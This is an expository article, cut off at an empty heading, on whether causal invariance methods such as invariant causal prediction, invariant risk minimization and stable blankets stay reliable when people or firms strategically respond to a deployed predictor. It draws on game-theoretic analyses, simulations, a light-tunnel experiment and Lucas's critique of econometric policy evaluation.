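# Whether causal invariance guarantees survive when other agents respond to the learner

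## What an invariance guarantee promises and how a response can break it

Causal invariance methods are techniques in statistics and machine learning for building predictors that keep working when conditions change. An ordinary learning algorithm uses every correlation in its training data, including those that hold only where and when the data were collected. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs in which most cows stand in green pasture and most camels in desert. The classifier can score well by recognizing the landscape, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. Invariance methods compare data from several settings and keep only the relations that are the same in all of them. The hope is that a relation that reflects how the outcome is produced will still hold when everything else changes.

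The theory behind these methods assumes that a new setting would have come about whichever predictor was in use. For many predictors this is false. Loan applicants find out what raises a credit score, drivers find out what lowers a premium, and rival firms adjust their own algorithms. Here the *learner* is the party that trains and deploys a predictor, or a policy for choosing actions, and a *responding agent* is a person, firm or system that observes or experiences the deployed model and changes its behaviour in response. The question is how much of the guarantee still holds when such agents help create the conditions in which the model has to work.

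### Structural causal models, environments and invariant sets

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable, each giving that variable as a function of its direct causes and an independent noise term. The direct causes of a variable are its parents. Three variables are enough for most purposes here:

- X1 = a random quantity with mean 0 and variance 1
- Y = X1 + e
- X2 = Y + u

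The noises e and u also have mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose that X1 is how much a student studies, Y is what the student knows, and X2 is a test score, each measured from its average. The learner sees X1 and X2 and wants to predict Y. (Arjovsky and colleagues open with the same model, using other variances.)

Each equation is a mechanism. An intervention replaces one or more equations and leaves the others unchanged. An examiner who gives everybody the same mark fixes X2 at a constant; an examiner who marks more generously adds c points to it. An environment is a setting with its own data distribution, which arises when some mechanisms change and others do not. These definitions assume what econometricians have long called autonomy, which means that one equation can be replaced without changing the others. Under this assumption, more generous marking does not change the link between study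 and knowledge. Whether this is true depends on how students and examiners behave, so it cannot be derived from the equations.

A set of features is invariant if the outcome has the same conditional distribution given those features in every environment considered. Suppose the environments differ only in how generously examiners mark. Then X1 alone is invariant, since students who study the same amount have the same distribution of knowledge everywhere. X1 and X2 together are not, because a student with a given amount of study and a score of 2 is likely to know less where marking is generous. The empty set is also invariant, though useless, but it stops being invariant if an added environment changes how much students study. Invariance is always relative to a list of environments, so a set can lose it when the list grows.

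### The guarantee and its price

Let A be the set of allowed environments. Suppose that in every environment in A, Y has the same equation and noise distribution, and the noise is independent of Y's parents. Then the distribution of Y given its parents is the same throughout A. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) prove this for linear models and extend it to nonlinear ones in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. This holds because an allowed intervention changes equations other than Y's, so for any given values of the parents, Y is still determined by the same function and noise with the same distribution.

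A predictor that reports the expected value of Y given its parents is therefore correct in every member of A if it is correct in one. This protects the learner against changes in every mechanism except Y's own. The protection depends on the independence condition. If parental income raises both study and knowledge, and the learner cannot observe it, then Y's noise is no longer independent of X1, and an environment that changes study habits will also change what a given amount of study indicates.

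A prediction rule can stay correct while its error changes. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, point out that the squared error of the parent predictor stays fixed when the noise is added to the outcome, as in the student example, but can otherwise vary as the parents' values shift. For a yes-or-no outcome, a perfectly calibrated forecast has an expected squared error of 0.09 where the outcome's probability is 0.1, and 0.25 where it is 0.5. If a new environment contains a larger share of cases with probability 0.5, the average error rises even though the rule is as correct as before.

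In the student example, this protection doubles the mean squared error in the original environment. The parent predictor, X1, misses by e and has an error of 1. The best predictor from both features there is 0.5 X1 + 0.5 X2, which equals X1 + 0.5e + 0.5u. It misses by 0.5e − 0.5u and has an error of 0.5. If a new environment adds c to every score, the full predictor rises by c/2 while knowledge stays the same, and its error becomes 0.5 + c²/4. The two predictors have equal error when c is about 1.41. At c = 3 the full predictor's error is 2.75, and it can grow without bound because the guarantee doesn't limit c.

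A change in X1 does not cause this damage. If students study more, their knowledge and scores rise together, and the full predictor stays just as accurate. Using an effect of the outcome as a predictor is risky because the mechanism that produces the effect may change. A learner with good reason to think that mechanism will hold loses accuracy by ignoring the effect. Strict invariance is meant for learners who lack such a reason. Arjovsky and colleagues observe that the rule based on X1 alone is the only one whose worst-case error is finite across all the interventions they allow.

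### Finding invariant relations in data

The learner seldom knows which features are the parents. Invariant causal prediction, proposed by Peters and colleagues, tests for each subset of the features whether Y, given that subset, has the same distribution in all training environments. In the linear version, this means the same regression coefficients and the same distribution of residuals. The method then reports the features that appear in every subset for which this hypothesis is not rejected. If each test rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α, the true parent set passes its test with probability at least 1 − α, and whenever it passes, every reported feature is a parent. The method is designed to avoid reporting false causes, and as a result it often reports few causes or none. With a single environment, every relation is trivially invariant and the report is normally empty.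 In 100 simulated scenarios, the method kept its rate of false selections at or below the 5 per cent target, while the rates of all the rival methods reached 40 per cent or more. It was the best method for recovering the exact set of parents in only 23 of the 100 scenarios.

Searching through subsets makes little sense when the features are pixels. Invariant risk minimization, from Arjovsky and colleagues, instead learns a representation, a function that turns raw inputs into new features, together with a predictor that works on top of it. It minimizes the total error over the training environments, subject to the condition that this one predictor is the best possible on top of the representation in each environment separately. Because this nested problem is hard, the practical version folds the predictor into the representation and adds a penalty. For each environment, it computes how steeply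 the error changes when all predictions are multiplied by a number slightly different from 1, squares that slope, and adds it with a weight λ. If the slope is zero in every environment, rescaling the predictions would not reduce the error in any of them. Unlike invariant causal prediction, the method allows the variance of the outcome's noise to differ between environments.

The original guarantee for invariant risk minimization covers only linear representations and linear predictors. Given enough sufficiently varied training environments, a relation that is invariant across them is invariant across all allowed environments. The method's inventors say they could not prove a nonlinear counterpart. To address this gap, *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method that obtains a nonlinear guarantee by adding assumptions about the hidden causes. It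 keeps the assumption that matters most here, that the outcome's distribution given its parents is the same in every environment, and describes it as a default in the field.

Later work disputes how often invariant risk minimization finds true invariances, even before any agent responds. Kühne and colleagues cite failures described in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) and *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), and construct two more. In one, a cause predicts a yes-or-no outcome with 75 per cent accuracy in every environment, while an effect of the outcome matches it 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the time in three training environments. If the learner is scored only on whether its answers are right, the best way to use the effect in all three is to predict that the outcome matches it. The criterion therefore accepts this rule, which is more accurate on average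 across them than predicting from the cause. In a fourth environment, the rule is right only 20 per cent of the time. Scoring probabilities instead of answers would have revealed the problem, because the probability that the effect matches the outcome differs between the training environments.

That remedy does not fix their other example, which bears more directly on responding agents. Two features receive the same shift in every training environment, so the shift cancels in their difference. A predictor built on the difference has a squared error of 2/3, compared with 1 for a predictor that uses no features. If one feature becomes pure noise in a new environment while the other still shifts, the error rises to 1 + (2 + δ²)/9, where δ is the shift. At δ = 5, the error is 4. The regularity held in training because of how those environments were generated, and an agent who can change one feature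 without the other can break it.

In *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020) extend the same reasoning from predictors to policies. They study reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Their environments share the same underlying states, reward, and rules for how actions lead from one state to another. Only the observations differ, for example because a robot's camera has moved or the lighting has changed. A representation that generalizes must then keep the indirect causes of reward as well as the direct ones, because a policy aims at the total reward over time. When the task is to balance a pole on a cart, position and angle determine the present reward, but predicting the future also requires the velocities. It is reasonable to assume that the rules stay the same when only the camera moves.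 But if the robot faces other agents who adapt to its policy, their behaviour is part of the rules, and changing the policy can change the rules.

### When the environment depends on the deployed model

When agents respond to the learner, the environment depends on the deployed model. Let f be the deployed predictor and E(f) the environment that results from deploying it. The literature on performative prediction expresses this dependence as a map from models to data distributions. In the student example, suppose that students gain from a high prediction and can inflate their scores through effort. Inflating a score by s takes effort s²/(2k), so a larger k makes inflation easier. If the predictor puts weight w on the score, the student gains ws minus the effort, and the best choice is s = kw. The parent predictor has w = 0 and induces no inflation. The full predictor has w = 0.5, so students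 inflate their scores by k/2 and its error becomes 0.5 + k²/16.

Two predictors thus no longer meet the same environment, and comparing them on common test data can mislead. It does not follow that the parent predictor always wins. In this example the full predictor remains the more accurate one until k exceeds about 2.83; below that, students game it and it is still better. (A learner who knew k could also subtract the expected inflation. The guarantee is of interest to one who does not.)

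The guarantee holds for every environment in A, so it holds for whichever one an agent picks, whatever the agent's reasons and however much it knows about f. A response can break the guarantee only by moving E(f) outside A, and whether it does so depends on which mechanism the response affects.

A response is *gaming* if it changes the features and the prediction but not the outcome, as score inflation does. Kühne and colleagues give the example of an insurer that prices policies partly by the colour of the car, so a driver who picks another colour gets a different quote with the same chance of an accident. A documented case is the keywords tag, a list of search terms that web page owners could fill in and visitors never saw. Google stopped using it for ranking after owners stuffed it with irrelevant words. The parent predictor is as safe against this kind of gaming as the theory says, provided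 that the learner has identified the parents correctly.

The driver might instead install safety equipment, which lowers both the predicted and the actual risk. A response that changes the outcome through its causes is called *improvement*, and it also stays inside A. When the students study more, X1 shifts but the parent predictor's error is still 1. In practice, the error can change if noise does not simply add to the outcome. Agents may also push the causes to values that the training data hardly covered, where the fitted rule extrapolates. Kühne and colleagues find in simulations that an adversary can exploit such regions when the learner has fitted the predictor to a finite sample.

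The guarantee fails when the response changes the mechanism that produces the outcome. Suppose students know that the model counts hours, so they study longer but absorb less, and each ends up knowing m less than the same hours of study used to produce. The equation is now Y = X1 − m + e. The parent predictor's error rises to 1 + m². The full predictor's error is lower, at 0.5 + m²/4, because it uses the test score, a feature that invariance methods discard but that reflects some of the lost knowledge. This reverses the ranking that held under large shifts in the score. The prediction can also affect the outcome directly, as when a lender who expects default charges a higher interest rate and so makes default more likely.

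Neither of the two main methods handles this case, because both assume from the start that it does not occur. Peters and colleagues relax the condition to allow interventions on the outcome in a few environments, without knowing in advance which ones. This helps a learner recover the old mechanism, but it is of little use if a new mechanism replaces the old one in every environment as soon as the model is deployed.

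Other learners who retrain on the data they see pose a different difficulty, because their response keeps changing. It may act on features, causes or the outcome's mechanism. Suppose students inflate their scores by k times the combined weight that two firms put on them, with k = 2. While only the first firm uses the score, with weight 0.5, inflation is 1 and that firm's error is 0.75. When its rival retrains and adopts the same weight, inflation doubles and the first firm's error rises to 1.5, although that firm has changed nothing. The inflated scores then enter the rival's next training set, and its weight changes again. A parent predictor's error would have stayed at 1 throughout, but only as long as none of the rival's successive models affected how study turns into knowledge. Existing theorems cover little of this setting. Peters and colleagues exclude feedback loops that pass through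 the outcome and leave general feedback as an open question, while Kühne and colleagues study a learner who commits to one predictor before anybody responds.

There are four views about what a learner should conclude. The most optimistic view is that the guarantee survives as long as agents cannot change the mechanism that produces the outcome and the learner predicts from the outcome's causal parents or from a suitable larger invariant set, the stable blanket. A much older criticism is that the guarantee fails, because the relations a learner finds in past data depend partly on the policy in force at the time and will change when the policy does. Others still look for invariance, but at a deeper level. They treat agents' preferences and the rules of their interaction as the fixed mechanisms and derive behaviour from an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by deviating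 alone. Some would give up invariance as the aim and look instead for a model that still fits the data best after its own deployment has changed them.

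## The case that invariant predictors stay safe against responding agents

On the most optimistic view, invariant predictors stay safe because agents who cannot change the outcome's mechanism can only choose among environments that the guarantee already covers. Kühne and colleagues develop this argument as a game between a learner and an agent. They show how the learner can recover some of the accuracy it loses by using the parent predictor, and they construct cases in which the argument fails.

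### The game

The learner moves first. It has data from one or more training environments and commits to a prediction function f. The agent then sees f, or probes it as a driver does who collects quotes from an insurer's website, and picks the environment e that gives it the highest utility, V_e(f). The learner bears R_e(f), the expected loss of f in that environment. Economists call a game in which one side commits and the other responds a Stackelberg game. If several environments suit the agent equally well, the learner reckons with the worst of them, so its task is to choose f to minimize

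- the largest R_e(f) among those environments e that maximize V_e(f)

Changing the function f alters the loss in every environment and can also alter which environment the agent picks. Kühne and colleagues suspect that this problem is hard in general, and they compare particular predictors instead of solving it.

A causal graph specifies the limits on what the agent can do. It represents the environment as an extra variable E, with an arrow to every feature whose mechanism the agent can change and no arrow to the outcome Y. The agent may fix such a feature at a constant, shift it, add noise to it, or make it depend on features that did not influence it before. The learner has to know which features the agent can change but needs to know little about what the agent wants. Earlier causal work on strategic classification, the study of agents who change their features at some cost, assumed that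 the learner knew those costs or could try out several predictors and observe the reactions.

Under suitable conditions on what each person can observe, thousands of drivers who each act for themselves are equivalent to one agent who chooses an environment for the whole population. Each driver chooses the best values for the features they can change, given what they can observe. The rule that maps observations to choices is itself a mechanism, and a single agent who maximized the drivers' average utility would choose the same rule. In simulations, the two versions produced almost identical results.

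### From the parents to the stable blanket

The parent predictor's guarantee holds in every environment the agent can choose, because no arrow runs from E to Y. With this predictor, an agent who cares only about the prediction also has no reason to change features that do not influence the parents.

The parent predictor is often less accurate than it needs to be, since agents cannot manipulate every effect of the outcome. Pfister, Williams and colleagues introduced the stable blanket in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (2019) to use the effects that stay reliable. They had in mind biological data, such as protein levels in the livers of mice on two different diets, not strategic agents. Kühne and colleagues illustrate the construction with a graph of five abstract features, which can be interpreted through the student example, where Y is again what a student knows.

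| Feature | Direct causes in training | Can the agent change its mechanism? | In the stable blanket? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1, hours of study | X2 | yes | yes |
| X2, earlier schooling | none | no | yes |
| X3, supervised exam | Y | no | yes |
| X4, homework grade | Y, X2 | yes | no |
| X5, class rank | X4 | no | no |

Study and earlier schooling are the parents of Y. The construction starts from the Markov blanket, which consists of Y's parents, its children (the variables it directly causes), and the children's other parents. Here the blanket is X1 to X4. Once the learner knows these four, class rank adds no information, because it depends on knowledge only through the homework grade. In a single environment, the Markov blanket gives the most accurate predictor.

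The learner next finds the children of Y that the agent can change. The homework grade is the only one. The agent can also change hours of study, but they are a cause of knowledge, so they can stay. The learner then removes the homework grade and everything downstream of it, including class rank. Nobody can tamper with class rank directly, but it is affected by whatever the agent has done to the homework grade. Kühne and colleagues call the removed features forbidden descendants. In general, holding fixed a common effect of the outcome and the environment creates a link between the two. For example, among students with the same homework grade, those at a school where copying is easy tend to know less.

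The stable blanket consists of the parents of Y, the children that survive the removal, and the other parents of those children. In this graph it is X1, X2 and X3. The supervised exam has no parent other than Y, but if its difficulty varied and the learner could observe it, difficulty would also belong to the blanket, because a mark is more informative when the learner knows how hard the exam was. Pfister and colleagues point out that the stable blanket equals the Markov blanket when no variable can be disturbed, and shrinks to the parents of Y when every variable except Y can be.

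### Guarantees against different kinds of agent

The stable-blanket predictor predicts Y by its expected value given the stable blanket. The basic result, Lemma 2 in Kühne and colleagues, is that no predictor that avoids the forbidden descendants has a lower expected loss in any environment the agent could choose. This holds for squared error and for any other loss under which the mean is the uniquely best forecast. Given the blanket, the other permitted features carry no further information about Y, so the best forecast from all permitted features uses the blanket alone. Because the blanket is invariant, that forecast is the same function in every environment. The parents are among the permitted features, so the parent predictor can at best match it. Pfister and colleagues had proved the weaker result that the blanket has the lowest average loss among invariant sets.

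This doesn't yet show which predictor has the lower loss in the game, because the two predictors may lead the agent to choose different environments. Theorem 3 resolves this for two kinds of agent. One is an adversary who maximizes the learner's loss. The stable-blanket predictor is at least as good as the parent predictor in each environment, so its worst-case loss cannot be larger.

The other kind of agent wants high predictions, or low ones, and incurs a cost for the changes it makes. Its utility is the average of α + βf(X) − c_e(X), where α and β are constants and the cost c_e does not depend on f. This fits the driver who wants a low premium, and the loan applicant who pays to appear on a stranger's well-kept credit card account. Both predictors report an expected outcome given an invariant set, so the average prediction equals the average outcome in any environment. The agent's utility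 is therefore α plus β times the average outcome, minus the average cost, whichever predictor the learner deploys. The agent picks the same environment in both cases, and the stable-blanket predictor is at least as accurate there as the other predictor. The equality also means that such an agent can raise the average prediction only by raising the average outcome.

The order can reverse when agents have other aims. Kühne and colleagues construct a case in which the agent sets a cause to 0 or 1, and the outcome then occurs with probability 1/2 or 1/3, respectively. An effect of the outcome equals the outcome when the cause is 1 and is always 0 when the cause is 0. The stable-blanket predictor uses this effect, so it is perfect when the cause is 1 and no better than the parent predictor when the cause is 0. If the agent wants the average squared prediction to be small, it sets the cause to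 1 against the parent predictor, since 1/9 is less than 1/4, and the learner's squared error is 2/9. Against the stable-blanket predictor, the same choice would produce a prediction of 1 in a third of cases and 0 in the rest, with an average square of 1/3. The agent therefore sets the cause to 0, avoiding the setting in which this predictor is perfect, and the learner's error rises from 2/9 to 1/4.

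The agent may also add arrows to the graph. A student who has already sat the supervised exam might decide how much homework to copy based on the result, which makes X4 newly dependent on X3. The learner knows only the training graph. Lemma 4 gives conditions under which that graph is enough. The new inputs must come from outside the forbidden descendants and must not include the outcome itself, and the new arrows must not create a cycle. Every new arrow then runs from a permitted feature to one the agent controls, so no permitted feature becomes a forbidden descendant and the stable blanket stays the same.

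These conditions are mainly about timing. They suit an applicant who makes all changes before submitting a form, but not one who changes a feature, watches how the system reacts, and then changes another. They also exclude agents who see the outcome before acting on a feature that the outcome did not previously influence. In such cases, the blanket that the learner reads off the training graph may contain a feature that agents can now disturb indirectly, and the blanket is then generally no longer invariant.

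### When features within the agent's reach are still useful

The comparisons so far leave out every predictor that uses a forbidden descendant. To judge those predictors, Kühne and colleagues replace the game with the simpler problem of minimizing the largest loss over all environments the agent could choose, whether or not it would want to. That largest loss is an upper limit on the learner's loss in the game, and finding it requires no knowledge of the agent's aims.

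Theorem 5 shows that the stable-blanket predictor solves this problem among all predictors, provided that the agent's possible interventions are strong enough. This means that for every environment e, there must be another, e′, in which the blanket features have the same distribution as in e and the forbidden descendants give no information about Y beyond what is in the permitted features. A simpler sufficient condition is that the agent can replace all the children of Y within its reach with pure noise, leaving everything else unchanged, and that no child of Y outside its reach is downstream of one within it. Health data would meet the second, graphical requirement if the children of a patient's medical condition were separate questionnaires and sensor readings, so that tampering with one did not affect the others.

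Strong interventions are enough to ensure that no rival predictor has a smaller worst loss than the stable-blanket predictor. In e′, no rival has a lower loss than the stable-blanket predictor. The stable-blanket predictor has the same loss in e′ as in e, because the joint distribution of the outcome and the blanket features has not changed. Any rival's worst loss is therefore at least as large as the stable-blanket predictor's loss in e, and this is true for every e.

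The argument no longer applies if agents can only make limited changes. In the three-variable student example, study (X1) is the only parent of Y, X2 is a test score that agents can shift, and the stable blanket is X1 alone. Suppose agents can shift the score by at most B points in either direction. A predictor with weight w on the score and 1 − w on study has a worst-case error of (1 − w)² + w²(1 + B²). The best w is 1/(2 + B²), so the score gets some weight for any finite B. The resulting error is (1 + B²)/(2 + B²), which is 0.67 for B = 1 and 0.91 for B = 3. It approaches the parent predictor's error of 1 as B grows but stays below it.

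Pfister and colleagues use the same three-variable structure to study ordinary regression on data pooled from several environments. If the shift has variance v across the training environments, regression gives the score a weight of 1/(2 + v). This is the weight with the best worst-case performance for shifts of up to √v points. Pooled regression therefore protects the learner against shifts of about the size seen in training, but not enough if agents respond more strongly.

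Strong interventions are not enough if the graph has the wrong shape. In Example 7 of Kühne and colleagues, Y is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent controls a switch X2, whose setting may depend on Y. A sensor X1 matches Y when the switch is at 0 and gives the wrong value with probability p < 1/2 when the switch is at 1. The switch is a child of Y that the agent can intervene on, and the sensor is downstream of the switch, so both are forbidden descendants and the stable blanket is empty. The stable-blanket predictor therefore always predicts 1/2 and has a squared error of 1/4.

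A learner can do better by using the switch to interpret the sensor. When the switch is at 0, the learner reports the sensor's value and makes no error. When the switch is at 1, the learner reports 1 − p if the sensor shows 1, and p if it shows 0. The squared error is then p² when the sensor is right, which happens with probability 1 − p, and (1 − p)² when it is wrong, which happens with probability p. The average is (1 − p)p² + p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p). Whatever the agent does with the switch, the total error is at most p(1 − p), which is always below 1/4. With p = 0.1, it is at most 0.09.

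The stable blanket misses this because it discards the sensor for being downstream of the switch, even though the agent can only turn the noise on and cannot change its rate. The better predictor isn't invariant in the usual sense. If the agent sets the switch equal to Y, the switch alone reveals Y and the predictor's reported probabilities are wrong, but its error stays within its limit. Kühne and colleagues prove a general result for regression with squared error. Suppose Y has a child that the agent cannot intervene on, and that child is downstream of another child of Y that the agent can intervene on. Every graph with this structure allows some model in which another predictor has a lower worst-case error than the stable blanket. Other models with the same graph may have no better predictor. For example, if Y's parents determine it completely, the stable-blanket predictor makes no errors.

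Minimizing worst-case error can also lead to the wrong choice when the agent has no reason to cause the worst case. The previous section described a predictor that uses the difference between two features and fails if one of them becomes pure noise. Suppose the shift is −1 and the agent wants low predictions. Turning that feature into noise would raise the average prediction from 0 to 1/3, so the agent leaves it alone. The difference predictor has a worst-case error of 4/3, but its error in this game is 2/3, compared with 1 for the stable-blanket predictor.

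### Simulations and the light tunnel

Kühne and colleagues simulate the game on the five-feature graph. Their agent consists of small neural networks that shift X1 and X4 by at most b, trained either to maximize the learner's squared error or to lower the average prediction. In the linear version, Y equals X1 + 0.8 X2 plus noise with variance 0.16, so the parent predictor has an error of 0.16 whatever the agent does. X3 equals 1.2Y plus noise with variance 0.25. The precisions (inverse variances) of independent sources of information add, so the stable-blanket predictor has an error of 1/(1/0.16 + 1.2²/0.25), or about 0.083. In the simulations, both predictors' errors stay constant as b grows, and the stable blanket's error is always lower.

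If nobody manipulates anything, a predictor that uses all five features has a far lower error than the stable-blanket predictor, about 0.016 when calculated from the same equations. But it puts a weight of about 0.57 on X4, so its error rises to about 0.35 if the agent shifts X4 by 1 for everybody. A shift of roughly 0.45 is enough to make it worse than the stable-blanket predictor. In the simulations, it also does well under weak interventions and much worse under stronger ones.

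In the same equations, the stable-blanket predictor gives X3 a weight of about 0.4, on the assumption that agents cannot manipulate it. If they can, a shift of about 0.7 eliminates the predictor's advantage over the parent predictor. The parent predictor does not require the learner to know which effects of the outcome agents can manipulate, which is a reason to prefer it when this knowledge is poor.

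The researchers also ran the game on a physical, computer-controlled light tunnel. A coloured light shines past three pairs of sensors, each with one infrared and one visible-light sensor. The outcome is whether the first pair's infrared reading exceeds 12,500. The learner predicts it from the settings of the red, green and blue lights and the readings of the second and third pairs. The agent can disturb the third pair with an extra infrared lamp and a polarizing filter, whose settings may depend on the outcome.

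The learner trained five predictors on data from three environments, with 10,000 observations each. Four were random forests, which average many decision trees. Each forest used a different set of features: the light settings alone, the settings with the second infrared reading, the settings with both readings of the second pair, or all seven features. The fifth predictor was stabilized classification, an adaptation of a method by Pfister and colleagues that requires no causal graph. It tests every subset of the features for invariance, keeps the invariant subsets that predict nearly as well as the best of them, and averages the predictors built on these.

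The agent had a list of 49 candidate environments and wanted to make the average prediction as low as possible. It received 500 observations for each candidate, and another 500 were used to measure the result. Only the predictor with all seven features gave the agent much influence over the average prediction, and this predictor had the largest error when the agent had many environments to choose from. Stabilized classification selected a single subset of features: the light settings and both readings of the second pair. It therefore matched the forest built on those features, and both had the lowest error once the agent could choose among five or more environments.

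This supports the theory on real hardware, but the test was fairly mild. At the widest setting reported, the agent could choose only among the 24 candidates closest to a reference environment, and this limit excluded the strongest reversals of the pattern seen in training. The agent was a search through a list the researchers had drawn up, so the experiment is not evidence of how people or firms respond.

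The light tunnel also showed that a learner can easily start from the wrong graph. According to published information about the device, the light settings should account for all the dependence between sensors at different positions, so the stable blanket would consist of the settings alone. Statistical tests rejected this, and the predictor based on the settings alone was less accurate than those that added the second pair. Kühne and colleagues suspect a hidden common cause, such as background light. To work out the blanket in that case, they use *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (Xiang, 2026), which extends the construction to graphs with unobserved variables.

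Such graphs may have several candidate blankets, and the graph doesn't always determine which one predicts best. There may also be no invariant set. This happens in the earlier case of unobserved parental income if agents can change how much they study, because including study in the predictor leads to wrong inferences from the new hours, while excluding it leaves out the knowledge gained from them.

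### A response that is known and costly

A learner who knows how agents will respond can do better than the invariant predictor. In the three-variable example, suppose an agent who shifts the test score by c has utility equal to k times the prediction, minus c²/2. As in the earlier example of score inflation, the best shift is c = kw, where w is the predictor's weight on the score. Let k be independent of everything else, and equal to +4 for half of the agents (students who want to look strong) and −4 for the other half (students who want to qualify for extra tuition). The average shift is zero, so the learner cannot correct for the shifts by subtracting a constant.

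With weight w on the score and 1 − w on study, the prediction misses the outcome by (1 − w)e − wu − wc, where e and u are the noises in knowledge and in the score. The mean squared error is

- (1 − w)² + w² + 16w⁴

The first two terms give the error when agents don't respond, and the last gives the error their manipulation adds. At w = 0.5, the best weight when agents don't respond, the error is 1.5. The parent predictor, with w = 0, has an error of 1. At w = 0.25 the error is 0.6875, the lowest that any linear predictor can reach. Agents still shift the score by one point in either direction at that weight, but the information left in the score reduces the error by more than the manipulation increases it.

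The parent predictor is not the best linear choice for any finite k. When w is small, the gain in accuracy is roughly proportional to w, while the damage is proportional to w⁴, so a small enough weight on the score always helps. The learner does not need to know k exactly. With w = 0.25, the error is 0.625 + k²/256, which stays below 1 until |k| exceeds about 9.8, more than twice the assumed value.

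All of this is consistent with the theorems of Kühne and colleagues. Because agents can manipulate the score, the stable blanket in this example is the parent set, so the two tie exactly. The worst-case result protects the learner against shifts of unlimited size, which agents with these manipulation costs would never choose. That protection is valuable to a learner who knows nothing about the costs, but a learner with even a rough estimate of them gives up too much to get it.

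### The assumptions that carry the result

Everything above depends on there being no arrow from E to Y. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) studies the case where the prediction affects the outcome, so people with the same features can have different outcomes once the model is in use. The parents of Y can then stop being an invariant set on deployment, and past data from environments without the model could not have revealed this.

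The game also assumes that causes do not form loops. Features may influence one another, and the agent may react to some of them, but no intervention can depend on its own consequences. Many economic systems do contain loops. Price and supply, for example, affect each other. Xiang shows how to find invariant sets in graphs with loops by treating the variables in a loop as one unit. The relation between these sets and the outcome stays the same under given interventions, but the results do not cover an agent who chooses the intervention after seeing the predictor.

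The argument so far covers a single learner that commits only once. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) instead analyses learners who retrain on the data that their own deployed models produce. *Causal Prediction Can Induce Performative Stability* (Kulynych, 2022) suggests that, in one causal model of how deployment changes the world, a predictor that uses a Markov blanket of the outcome might not need such retraining. But this argument also concerns a single predictor, not rival firms whose models keep changing in response to one another.

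Finally, the theorems are about ideal predictors, which give the true expected outcome for every combination of feature values, whereas a real learner has only an estimate. Under squared error, the estimate's loss is the ideal predictor's loss plus the average squared gap between the two, and agents widen this gap when they exploit poorly fitted regions. In the nonlinear simulations of Kühne and colleagues, the gap accounted for the whole rise in the parent predictor's error as the agent's reach grew from b = 0.25 to b = 1, but only about a fifth of the rise in the stable-blanket predictor's error. The rest arose because the agent pushed the outcome into a range where X3 is less informative, which would have raised the ideal predictor's error as well. Increasing the training sample from 1,000 to 50,000 observations made the errors of both predictors steadier but did not fix the predictor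 that used all five features. No theorem yet establishes how much data a learner needs to keep the estimation error small after agents respond.

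## The case that learned relations change with the learner's policy

The guarantees for the parent predictor and the stable blanket assume that agents cannot change the mechanism that produces the outcome. Economists have long doubted this assumption when the outcome is something people decide, such as how much to save, invest or produce. People base these decisions partly on the policy they expect, so a government that uses old data to choose a new policy has the same problem as a learner that uses old data to choose a model.

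### Lucas's argument

In the early 1970s, economists compared government policies by simulating them on large statistical models of the economy. They estimated the equations from past data, then held them fixed while they fed in one policy after another. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that such comparisons are invalid however well the model fits the past. His argument has four steps:

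1. The equations describe decisions, such as how much a household spends at a given income.
2. The best decision depends on what the household or firm expects, including what it expects of policy.
3. If policy changes and people understand the change, their expectations change, and so does the rule by which they decide.
4. The equations therefore change with the policy, and a simulation that holds them fixed gives the wrong result.

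One of his examples is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. The leading models implied that a government could keep unemployment low for good by accepting more inflation. Lucas derived a version of the curve, with output in place of unemployment, from the decisions of individual suppliers. Each supplier sees the price in its own market but not the general price level, and wants to produce more only if its own price has risen relative to others. When its price is higher than expected, it cannot tell how much of the rise is general. It attributes a share h of the surprise to its own market, where h is the variance of market-specific price changes divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of surprises in the general price level. If β measures how strongly supply responds to relative prices, then:

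- output above trend = hβ × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose that β is 1, the two variances are equal, and inflation has fluctuated around 2 per cent for so long that everybody expects 2 per cent. An economist who regresses output on inflation finds that output's deviation from trend, in percentage points, equals 0.5 × inflation − 1. The relation is stable, and including past inflation in the regression does not improve its predictions. A government that trusts this relation might raise average inflation to 4 per cent, hoping to keep output 1 per cent above trend. But once suppliers expect 4 per cent, the intercept falls from −1 to −2 and output returns to trend. If the new policy also triples the variance of general price surprises, h falls from 1/2 to 1/4 and the slope halves.

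Lucas used a second example to show that the errors can be large. The United States introduced a tax credit for investment in 1962, and the economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated the effects of such policies as if firms believed every tax change to be permanent. Lucas put the annual cost of capital at 14 per cent and depreciation at 15 per cent. At those rates, a credit of 10 on a machine that costs 100 is worth 11.40 to the firm a year later. If the credit is permanent, the firm also loses 8.50 on the machine's resale value, because buyers can get the credit on a new one, so its net gain is 2.90.

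If the firm is sure the credit will lapse within a year, it gains the full 11.40. It also has a reason not to buy in years without the credit. If there is a one-in-five chance that the credit will return next year, buying without it means an expected loss of 1.70 in resale value. The difference between a year with the credit and a year without it is 13.10, about 4.5 times the gain from a permanent credit. If the credit came and went every other year, the ratio would be about 7. In Lucas's model, the effect on investment grows in the same proportion. He cautions that these ratios assume firms fully adjust their capital within a year and would probably be smaller under more realistic delays.

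Lucas accepted that the models forecast well over short periods. He pointed out that forecasters ignored most data from before 1947, re-estimated their equations often, and adjusted the intercepts when recent errors all ran in one direction. Frequent refitting lets a model track drifting coefficients, whatever the cause, but it doesn't show what would happen under a policy nobody has tried. Similarly, a learner whose retrained model always does well on last month's data has learned little about how a very different model would perform.

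### Autonomy and observed constancy

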